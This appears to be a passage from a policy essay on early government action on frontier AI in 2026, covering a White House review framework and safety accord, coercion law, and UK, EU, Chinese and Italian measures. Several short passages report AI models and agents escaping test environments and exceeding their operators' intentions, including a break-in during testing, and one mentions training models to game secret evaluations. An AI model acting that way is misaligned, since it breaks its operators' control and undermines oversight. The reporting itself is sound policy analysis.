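In late June, while officials were still designing the process, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to approved partners. No rule required OpenAI to agree, but Anthropic's models had just gone off the market under an export order, so the request put more pressure on OpenAI than it would have in May.

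### The unpublished framework

On 4 August the White House presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, and they accepted it. The administration does not plan to publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources and press reports. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) brings these together.

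The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. One source told Nolan that it doesn't clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or the national security risk. Companies should submit a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and officials from several agencies review it. During the review the model stays in a high-security environment, and even the developer's employees have limited access. A company can use a powerful model internally for months before selling it, a danger that many proposals overlook and that these limits would address.

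The framework appears to leave out models with published weights, which is odd because developers can't withdraw these models once they are released. The Chinese developers whose open models worry Washington probably wouldn't have volunteered anyway, but American developers might have. Some companies that publish weights fear that customers will now prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

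Keeping the tests secret makes sense, because developers could otherwise train a model to score well on them and attackers could learn what defenders look for. The reason for keeping the definitions secret is much less clear. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable federal rules, complained that a rulebook for protecting the public doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that usually opposes regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the work in public view.

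### The White House accord of September 2026

Trump signed a very short accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia on 29 September. The text is public, and its four clauses are reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* and The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*.

| Clause | What each company promises | What the clause leaves open |
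|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to ensure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Which results should make the company stop training or delay a release |
| Internal team | To have staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Whether this team can overrule colleagues who want to launch |
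| Outside auditor | To have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Who is qualified, what counts as independent, and whether the public sees the findings |
| Board committee | To have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that the company fixes any problems | What makes a director independent |

The wording about hacking reflects recent events. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their test environments.

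The auditor clause matters most to outsiders, since under the other three the company checks itself. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells AI audits, warns that two companies could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. For example, Desai (2026) explains in *Schellman CEO* that an auditor might have helped design the controls it is judging, or might agree to leave the largest dangers out of its review. She has a commercial interest in stricter standards, but her objection follows from the accord's wording.

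The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* presents the same freedom as a strength. Companies can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one, and they can change their methods as models change. This is a fair argument against licensing auditors today, when few people have the necessary skills, but it doesn't apply to requiring a company to disclose who the auditor was, what it examined and what else it sells to the company. Disclosure would cost little and let customers judge the audit for themselves.

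The fourth clause is weakest where one person controls the company. Mark Zuckerberg, for instance, holds most of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can vote out directors who resist him.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". The Cato Institute suggests that the FTC could punish a signatory for breaking a public promise, which might also give the accord some legal force. It would be easy to punish a company that falsely claimed to have an auditor, but hard to punish one that had hired a lenient auditor, because the accord never said how strict an auditor must be.

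The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. Competitors who meet can break antitrust law if they agree to hold back their products, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for voluntary agreements made under its procedures. Those procedures require published rules and government supervision, which the accord lacks.

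### The Super Intelligence Force and the first deadlines

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. They have 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to consult companies, consumers, religious organisations and others, and to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The Force has no new power over companies, though the FTC and the Pentagon have each already acted against an AI developer.

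At a meeting in December, the Force and the six companies agreed on dates for the auditors, the board committees and the accord's other clauses. By the end of the year, each company is to form its internal team and announce how it will put its controls in place. The companies also committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, CNA reported. The auditors are due by the end of December, a month before the deadline for the standards they would presumably use.

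These are plans, and as of early December no public report confirms that any company has completed all four steps. Many developers already had internal safety teams, so some of the promises require little new work. The first real test will be whether an auditor reports unwelcome findings and how the company responds.

### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may ask a company for almost anything, but the Constitution limits what they may threaten. The leading recent case is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting in 2018, Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, urged insurers and banks to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she also privately told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be less interested in unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups.

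The Supreme Court held unanimously that, if this was true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not threaten to use government power to punish or suppress its speech. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges consider the official's wording and tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned bad consequences. No single factor is decisive. An appeals court later found Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

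Statements about AI by two officials would interest a judge applying this test. Kessler testified in July about his bureau's "tools", and Michael has said the government would probably impose export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute. Both work for departments with power over AI companies, and both mentioned consequences.

But *Vullo* protects speech, and a request to hold back a model while testers check whether it can hack into hospitals isn't aimed at anyone's opinions. The developer would first have to convince a judge that releasing the model is a form of speech, which is unsettled. It would have a much stronger case if an official threatened it with export controls to change its chatbot's answers about an election.

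Customers who lose a model because its developer gave in to government pressure would find it even harder to sue. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that people who said federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove their posts lacked standing to sue. They had not shown that they were likely to suffer further harm because of the officials rather than the companies' own policies.

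The Cato Institute argues that the present arrangements are less voluntary than they look. Companies have made written promises, but the government hasn't said which agency judges whether they have kept them, what counts as a breach or what the penalty would be. A company that can't tell how much cooperation is enough has reason to agree to everything. A future president could use the same uncertainty against a developer whose chatbot he considered politically biased.

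A company can sue even when the government keeps its reasons private, although Cato suggests otherwise. Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designations, and Legion LegalTech sued over an export order whose justification officials had not published. Cato's complaint is much stronger when pressure ends in an agreement. A company that quietly delays a model has no order to challenge, and it is unlikely to sue officials whose goodwill it needs for the next release.

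Officials could reduce this problem without giving up voluntary agreements. They could publish what they expect of companies, put each request and its reasons in writing, and state that refusing a voluntary review will not by itself lead to export controls. They would lose some bargaining power, since the vagueness is part of what makes companies comply.

### The case for voluntary agreements

The main advantage of such agreements is speed. In about two months, the administration went from an order to a framework that the largest developers accepted, much faster than it could have made a binding rule. If the framework turns out badly, officials can change it at the next meeting.

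Agreements can also give officials access to unreleased models, which they might not be able to demand under the Defense Production Act. A company that cooperates willingly may explain how its model works, while one under orders might give investigators only what the law requires.

The information still comes mainly from companies that choose to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if a major developer declines. A careless developer has the most reason to decline. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants mandatory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful. If she is right, relying on voluntary participation will become riskier.

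Defenders can answer that voluntary practice prepares the way for law. The accord accepts that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Crowell & Moring observe that the FRONTIER Act already contains several of the same ideas, including internal risk management and independent evaluation. California also passed laws this autumn setting up a process for validating AI auditors. Legislators can write better rules after seeing companies try the measures, and companies find it harder to call a rule unworkable when they have been following it.

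An agreement can also take the place of a law by letting officials say they have dealt with the problem. Trump presented the accord as a reason companies could police themselves without further regulation. The accord could instead help Congress, depending partly on what Congress can learn from it. The first audits could show how much a thorough review costs and which controls fail, but the accord does not require the companies to publish those audits.

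## Early action in the United Kingdom, the European Union and China

Britain also relies on voluntary access to frontier models, but its ministers could make that access a legal requirement more easily than an American president could. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can usually pass its bills, and British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. The European Union takes years to agree a law, which then binds companies in all 27 member countries. In China, government departments can issue binding rules themselves.

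### What Britain's testing institute can and cannot do

British ministers can do many of the things a private person may do, such as hiring experts or signing agreements, without a specific statute, provided Parliament has approved the money. But they need a statute to make a company hand over a model. English judges ruled in 1610 that the king could not create an offence by proclamation, and the same principle limits ministers today.

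In 2023 the UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute by ministerial decision to test frontier models. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), traces the institute to commitments made at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. The institute has more than 100 technical specialists. If a developer agrees, they can test a model before release, try to defeat its safeguards and help the company strengthen them.

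The institute can't require any of this. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that companies will give access to new models, disclose incidents, or act when the institute thinks a model is more dangerous than they do. British regulators can't fill the gap, because they lack the power to test AI systems before release or to block them, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

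The institute's access to models also depends on the US government. In October, Narayan told Parliament that ministers had spent weeks in talks with developers and the US government to "retain access" to models before their release (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). By then the institute was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* says the institute had access "once again", which suggests that it had temporarily lost access.

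A statute would not fully solve this problem, because most leading developers are American or Chinese. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but a developer might then sell it there later or not at all. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. Smith blames regulation, but Britain had no AI statute, so avoiding one has not been enough to prevent delays.

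The institute has had a safety failure of its own. Narayan's September update lists it with OpenAI and Anthropic among the organisations whose AI agents went beyond what their operators intended during tests that summer. The institute responded responsibly by stopping the work, investigating and publishing the results, but Parliament has never set out in a founding statute how it should run dangerous tests or account for them.

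### Why the promised British bill has not come

Labour won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. More than two years later, the government has not introduced a bill. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports no progress under Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026.

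No constitutional obstacle prevents Parliament from passing an AI bill quickly. In March 2020 it passed the Coronavirus Act, which was hundreds of pages long, within a week. Ministers have given political reasons for the lack of an AI bill. In a written answer of February 2026, Narayan said the government wants to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. In a Lords debate in July, a minister answered a question about AI legislation by pointing to a bill on regulation for growth. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying legislation partly to stay in step with the Trump administration.

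Regulating at the point of use makes sense for a hiring tool, since the employer decides how to use it. It makes less sense for the companies named in Labour's promise, because their models can do damage before any customer has them, as with the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened during a test.

In his September update, Narayan did not announce a frontier AI bill. He argued that existing security practices and thorough monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He relied instead on security guidance, £115 million for biosecurity and incident response, and the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as health and energy. If he is right, Britain may not need new technical standards. But OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own institute all failed to take adequate precautions, which is a good argument for making existing practices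 compulsory.

A week later, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. The committee focused mainly on discrimination, privacy and access to redress. Its chair, Alex Sobel, had separately introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. The government declined to support that bill but was exploring narrower national security measures, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). In its reply to the committee, the government did not commit to an AI bill, an oversight body or a statutory footing for the institute, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*.

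In its November report, the business committee went further on frontier models, calling for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from the institute. The regulator could pause high-risk training, prohibit a release or suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Keeping the two bodies separate may make developers more open with testers, who couldn't punish them.

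Ministers have begun to add AI to the cyber security bill through an amendment tabled on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment is meant to help establish how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith thinks it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require tests. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, thinks it does too little. In *Cyber security*, he describes a power to gather information after an incident caused by a "loss of oversight or control", and says near misses would be reported voluntarily, if at all. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her.

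On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that people must always keep control of AI. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI and promised to seek an international agreement. But he only asked companies to be transparent and work with the institute, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

### Precaution in EU law

Article 191 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU to base its environmental policy on the precautionary principle. The treaty doesn't define the principle, but it requires policymakers to consider the scientific data and the costs and benefits of acting or not acting. EU courts have also applied the principle to public health.

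In February 2000 the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, published a communication on how to use the principle. Officials should first identify a possible danger and evaluate the science as fully as they can. Any measure they then take should:

- be proportionate to the level of protection they want;
- treat similar situations alike;
- be consistent with measures already taken in similar cases;
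- follow an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting;
- remain open to review as new data arrive;
- make clear who must produce the missing evidence.

The communication is guidance, but two years later an EU court decided how much evidence precaution legally requires. The case concerned virginiamycin, a Pfizer antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to speed up growth. Some scientists feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, making related medicines less effective. Denmark had warned of the danger, but the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition found no immediate risk to public health there. The Council, made up of ministers from the member countries, still banned the additive in December 1998.

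Pfizer sued and lost in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (case T-13/99, 2002). The Court of First Instance ruled that authorities need not wait for conclusive proof or for people to fall ill, but may not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk. Scientists must first assess the danger independently, using the best available data, and politicians then decide how much risk is acceptable. Politicians may depart from the scientists' advice only if they give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The judges thought the Council had done so by relying on other research and on parts of the committee's own report.

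Judge Wright took a similar position in the American leaded petrol case. Under the *Pfizer* standard, a theoretical argument that a future model might escape human control would by itself be weak support for a precaution.

### The AI Act

The EU based its AI Act on its powers over the single market and data protection, not on Article 191. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added most of the rules on general-purpose models during the negotiations. The Act became law in August 2024.

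The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a small piece of text). A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would use about 1.2 × 10^25 operations and cross the threshold. A model with half as many parameters trained on the same data would use about 6 × 10^24 operations and fall below the threshold, even if it had dangerous abilities.

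The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception but must supply the evidence. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. It can adjust the threshold too, unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. Developers of designated models must test them, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents.

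This is early action by statute. The duties apply without proof that a particular model is dangerous, but elected legislators agreed to that rule. A developer would struggle to argue that officials had stretched an old law, an argument it could make in the United States.

The duties on general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

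An amending law known as the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed other duties. The rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were due in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, arguing that companies needed technical standards that were not yet ready. Legislators therefore took about eight months to postpone duties that had taken more than three years to agree. Even a detailed statute can change quickly when most governments want to relax it, though people affected by a faulty hiring system will wait longer for protection.

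### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority had already used an existing EU privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, to act quickly against OpenAI. On 20 March 2023 a software fault exposed some ChatGPT users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later, the authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The authority's president signed the order alone under an urgency procedure, subject to approval by his colleagues.

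The authority gave several grounds besides the breach. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, and seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and OpenAI did not check whether users were old enough. These complaints concerned privacy and children rather than catastrophic risk, but OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT throughout Italy.

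On 11 April the authority set conditions for ChatGPT's return. OpenAI had to explain its data processing, identify a lawful basis for training, and let people object to the use of their data or have false information corrected or erased. It also had to ask users' ages, plan a stronger age check, and run a public information campaign. Most conditions had a deadline of 30 April. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, about four weeks after blocking it.

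The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a website for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Use of tools to get round internet blocks rose. The ban therefore seems to have been less disruptive than its first days suggested, partly because people could evade it.

The authority continued its investigation after ChatGPT returned, and in December 2024 it announced a €15 million fine. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and appealed. A court in Rome suspended it in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. The penalty failed after years of proceedings, but the authority had already got most of what it wanted, because OpenAI had long since made the changes in response to an order that lasted weeks.

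### China's interim measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023 and invited comments for a month. In July it issued the final Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services jointly with six other departments, including the ministries of education and public security. The measures took effect on 15 August.

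The departments cited existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress as the basis for their rules, so they did not need a new law from the National People's Congress, China's legislature. Under Chinese law, a department may not add to people's obligations without a basis in a law or a regulation from the central government. But the existing laws are broad, and Chinese courts, unlike American ones, can't annul a department's rules. A company that thinks the departments have gone too far can do little except try to persuade them to change the rules.

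Persuasion seems to have softened China's draft measures, which would have made companies guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and retrain a model within three months if it produced banned content. The final measures require companies to take steps to improve the data and drop the three-month deadline. They also exempt research and services not offered to the public in mainland China. Companies must still prevent content that the state forbids, such as calls to overthrow the socialist system. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

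Chinese departments can revise interim measures in much the same way they issue them. They publish a draft, normally allow at least 30 days for comments, and then issue a new version. Officials expect to change the measures, as the name "interim" implies, but the measures have no expiry date. Officials have often added to them instead of rewriting them. For example, a technical committee published detailed safety requirements in 2024, and rules on labelling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025. This lets officials adjust quickly, but a company may have to read several documents to learn what a short rule requires.

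It is harder to judge how much public opinion constrains the government in China, because people can't vote the government out. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos cautions that its online sample in China is more urban, educated and wealthy than the population as a whole. The survey also can't show how freely people answered, or whether they would accept a particular restriction on AI.

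Some evidence suggests that Chinese officials pay attention to the public. In a 2013 paper, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts studied millions of Chinese social media posts and found that censors often left criticism of the government alone but removed posts that might bring people together to act. In late 2022 the government abandoned its strict coronavirus controls soon after street protests, though the virus was also spreading out of control and the economy was suffering. So officials may worry less about whether most people like an AI rule than about whether anger over it could spread. Outsiders don't know how often this worry has changed a rule, because government departments don't publish their internal debates.

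### Speed, legal security and reversal

| Measure | Time taken | Binding on companies? | How it can end or change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | About 7 months, from the announcement of a taskforce to the institute's launch | No | Ministers decide |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | More than 4 years from proposal to first duties, then another year to enforcement | Yes | A new EU law, though the Commission can adjust the threshold |
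| Italian order | 10 days after the data breach | Yes | The authority or a court lifts it |
| China's interim measures | 4 months from draft to effect | Yes | The departments revise or repeal them |

The British institute is legally secure mainly because it doesn't force companies to do anything they could challenge in court. The AI Act is much more useful against a developer that refuses to cooperate, but the EU took years to write it. China issued binding rules quickly, but without independent checks on whether the departments had exceeded their powers or misjudged the danger. The officials who issue these measures have much more legal security than the companies that have to obey them.

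How easily a policy can be reversed also depends on who has to agree. British ministers could close the institute without asking Parliament, even if its tests were finding serious dangers. Chinese departments can drop a rule that isn't working, but can tighten it just as easily. The AI Act protects companies and the public better against a sudden change of policy, although the Omnibus shows that this protection has limits.

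The Italian order came closest to combining speed with a legal check, because the authority acted under a statute and OpenAI could challenge the order in court. The authority could act quickly partly because OpenAI then had no office in the EU. OpenAI has since opened one in Ireland, so the Irish authority now takes the lead on most complaints about the company. The Italian authority can still act at once against a company with no EU base, as it did against the Chinese developer DeepSeek in January 2025.

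The Italian authority also told OpenAI within two weeks what it had to change. Six days after the American letter of June 2026, members of Congress were still asking what Anthropic would have to do to get the export controls lifted.

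## How early measures last, lapse or become law

A measure can fail and still have lasting effects, as OpenAI's annulled fine in Italy shows. The table compares the main American cases with the Italian one. "Reversibility" means how easily officials could have undone the measure at the time.

| Measure | Legal basis | Evidence at the time | Public attention | Reversibility | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
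| Destroyers for Britain, 1940 | Strained reading of old statutes | War under way, Britain's survival uncertain | High | Low once the ships had sailed | Congress adopted the wider policy in Lend-Lease |
| Delay of thalidomide, 1960 | Clear power under a 1938 statute | Weak safety data, birth defects unknown | Almost none | High | Congress strengthened the power in 1962 |
| Limits on lead in petrol, 1973 | Clean Air Act | Lead known to be toxic, petrol's share disputed | General concern about pollution | Moderate | Upheld in court, then tightened |
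| Swine flu vaccination, 1976 | Money from Congress | One outbreak, long odds of a pandemic | Low, then high | None for people already vaccinated | Suspended after eleven weeks |
| Recombinant DNA guidelines, 1976 | Conditions on grants | No known harm | High in Cambridge, low elsewhere | High | Relaxed as experience grew |
| Ban on most CFC sprays, 1978 | Toxic Substances Control Act | Theory without measured damage | High among shoppers | High | A treaty extended the controls |
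| Year 2000 repairs, 1998–99 | Executive order and existing powers | Known fault, unknown consequences | High, then falling | Low, as the money was spent | Ended after the date passed |
| AI reporting duties, 2023 | Defense Production Act | Forecasts and early tests | Low among voters | High | Revoked by the next president |
| Italian order on ChatGPT, 2023 | EU privacy law | A confirmed data breach | High once the service stopped | High | Lifted after OpenAI made changes |
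| Supply-chain designations of Anthropic, 2026 | Two procurement laws | A four-page memorandum | High | High | One struck down, one upheld |
| Export letter to Anthropic, 2026 | Export law, disputed | A jailbreak of disputed severity | High once the models went offline | High | Lifted after eighteen days |
| White House accord, 2026 | None | Real break-ins, wider danger unproven | High | High | In force, with its first deadlines still ahead |

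Most of the measures that lasted for years started from a clear statute or gained one. The exception is the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA, which still apply to federally funded laboratories fifty years later. The NIH still funds the research, so it can still attach conditions.

### How measures end

An executive order is the easiest measure to remove. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. An agency's rule takes longer to remove, but officials can stop enforcing it in the meantime. The Commerce Department left the AI Diffusion Rule unenforced for eighteen months before formally rescinding it on 19 November 2026, which also removed the control on model weights, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Until then, a company that wanted to send weights abroad could rely only on the department's statement that it would not enforce the rule.

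A defeat in court may only move a policy to another law, as it did with the ban on TikTok.

Some measures expire without opposition. The 1998 law that encouraged companies to share information about their Year 2000 repairs protected only statements made up to July 2001, and by then hardly anyone needed it. Choosing an expiry date for a measure against AI is much harder, because nobody knows when the danger will have passed.

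Officials can also loosen a measure as evidence comes in that the danger is smaller, as the NIH did. But they sometimes loosen one for other reasons. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, which includes hiring systems, because technical standards weren't ready.

Lastly, a legislature can write into law what officials began. In the leaded petrol case, the court ruled by a single vote that the EPA could act on a danger without proof of actual harm. In 1977 Congress wrote a similar standard into the Clean Air Act, letting the agency regulate pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. In 1990 Congress banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from 1996. By 1990 refiners had removed most of the lead, so the ban cost them little. Legislators may find it easiest to adopt an early measure once companies have already paid to comply with it.

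### What helps a measure survive

In *Reforms at Risk* (2008), the American political scientist Eric Patashnik followed several reforms for years after Congress passed them. He found that a reform is more likely to last if it creates groups that gain from it, and if people make investments that would lose value if Congress reversed it.

One of his examples is airline deregulation. A federal board controlled fares and routes until Congress began removing those controls in 1978. New low-fare airlines then entered the market, and older ones rebuilt their networks around hub airports. Anyone who wanted the old system back would have had to fight companies that had organised their whole business around the new one. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 was less durable. Congress abolished many special tax breaks and lowered tax rates in exchange. Most people gained a little from a simpler system, but few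 had invested anything in keeping it simple, and Congress soon began adding new breaks.

On this account, a duty to have AI models audited has a good chance of lasting. Audit firms would hire specialists and developers would build internal teams, and both might later defend the duty against rivals that hadn't paid for either. Biden's reporting duties did not last long enough to gain such defenders. The June export letter had even less support, because it cost Anthropic and its customers a great deal and no company had built anything that depended on its staying in force.

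Patashnik's theory explains how long a measure lasts, but it doesn't show whether the measure is worth keeping. An auditing industry would have the same reason to defend audits that never found a problem as audits that did.

### Expiry dates, triggers and reports

An expiry date changes who has to agree for a measure to continue. The House, the Senate and the president can each normally block a new law. Any one of them can therefore keep a permanent statute in force by blocking its repeal, but all three must normally agree to renew a statute that expires. This makes a bad measure easier to end, but it also lets any one of them end a good measure by blocking its renewal. For example, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped hold up the long-term renewal of a 2015 law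 that lets companies share information about cyber threats.

Expiry dates also work badly if legislators don't know what officials have been doing. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed in 2001 after the September 11 attacks, let the government demand business records. Congress gave it an expiry date but renewed it several times before Edward Snowden revealed in 2013 that the National Security Agency had been using it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress banned that bulk collection in 2015 and let the power lapse in 2020. A duty to report to the legislature makes an expiry date much more useful, provided the reports reach members who have time to read them and can understand them.

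When officials publish triggers and stopping conditions, companies know what will bring a measure into force and what will end it. The Italian authority, for example, gave OpenAI a list of the conditions that would end its measure. Without such a list, officials can keep finding new reasons to continue, and even honest officials may not notice that they are doing so.

### The democratic objection

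Many people object to early action, even when it is well designed, because an official who acts without a statute or public demand relies on her own judgment that the danger justifies acting. That judgment may be wrong, and legislative debate gives opponents a chance to find the mistake before anyone has to comply.

The official may also be serving herself. Judge Lin's findings about Anthropic suggest that officials can present retaliation as national security. An official who can hold back a product worth billions can also use that power to reward friends. Even an honest official has a bias toward delay, because people will blame her for a disaster she allowed but will seldom notice a useful product she delayed.

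Voters cannot easily correct an official who acts quietly. Officials find this easiest when few people are watching, which is also when voters are least able to punish them at an election. Voters and legislators who know about a danger but still prefer to spend their time on the cost of living have made a choice, even if specialists think it a poor one.

Temporary powers also tend to stay. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely do. The Act let Congress end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that such procedures were unconstitutional, so Congress now has to pass a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency Trump had declared to pay for a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and Congress failed to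 override either veto.

A president needs majorities in both houses to gain a new power through legislation, but can claim one without Congress and keep it with the support of 34 senators, enough to sustain a veto, unless a court steps in. Someone who believes that people are entitled to decide which risks they live with will object to this even when the president is right about the danger.

This objection is strong against broad and lasting controls but weaker as a case for doing nothing. If officials wait, the company that releases the model decides how much risk the public bears, and voters didn't choose its directors either. The objection is also much weaker against an order that lasts two weeks than against one that lasts two years, and most theories of emergency power start from that difference.

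### Three replies

The American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed an "emergency constitution" in 2004, mainly with terrorism in mind. The president could use emergency powers alone for a week or two while the legislature convened. A simple majority could then extend the powers for about two months. Each further two-month extension would need a larger majority, first 60%, then 70%, then 80%. He also wanted opposition members to have a majority on the committees overseeing the emergency.

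The Senate that takes office in January will have 56 Democrats and 44 Republicans. A measure that every Democrat supported would need four Republican votes for the first of these larger majorities, 14 for the next and 24 after that. Only a measure with wide support from both parties could last much beyond half a year.

Ackerman's scheme suits a danger that fades. After a terrorist attack, the police gradually learn whether more are coming, so the case for special powers should weaken. The danger from AI may instead grow, in which case a fifth of the legislature could end a measure when it was most needed. A defender could answer that Congress should have passed an ordinary statute by then, which needs no emergency. That works if Congress can pass one within six months, but it has failed to do so for several years.

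Oren Gross, another legal scholar, argued in *Chaos and Rules* (2003) that officials who must break the law in an emergency should admit it, explain why, and let the public decide whether to forgive them. A legislature might pass a law to protect them, for instance, or a jury might refuse to convict. Gross reasoned that an official who claims to be obeying the law has to stretch it, and that anyone can then use the stretched reading later. Jackson's opinion on the destroyers is an example of such a reading.

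Gross's approach depends on officials being candid, which they often are not. Roosevelt, for example, left out the facts about the *Greer* that would have hurt his case. The approach also depends on the public paying enough attention to reach a verdict. Even then, people are likely to judge by how things turned out, so whether an official is forgiven or goes to prison may depend more on luck than on how careful the official was. A company that receives an order its author admits is illegal also still has to decide what to do.

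In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges and legislators should largely defer to the executive in an emergency, because it has better information and can act faster. They see no good reason to think the executive gets the balance between security and liberty wrong more often in emergencies than at other times. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they add that politics restrains presidents more than law does. A president needs public trust to get anything done, and can earn it by giving up some control, for example by appointing members of the other party or an independent commission.

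Their point about speed applies to AI, but their point about information applies only partly, because while the executive may know more than judges about foreign spies, developers know more than the executive about their own models. Political restraint is also weakest for measures that voters don't notice. Voters punished Trump's party in November 2026, but that result doesn't show whether they approved of an export letter sent in June.

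Ackerman's approach seems best suited to orders that stop a company from releasing or using a model, since those do the most damage when they are wrong. A duty to report test results restricts a company much less, and requiring 80% of legislators to vote to renew it would be excessive.

### Whether false alarms reduce later compliance

If early action often proves unnecessary, people may start to ignore warnings. Most research on this "cry wolf" effect concerns weather warnings, because forecasters issue many of them and people soon learn which were wrong.

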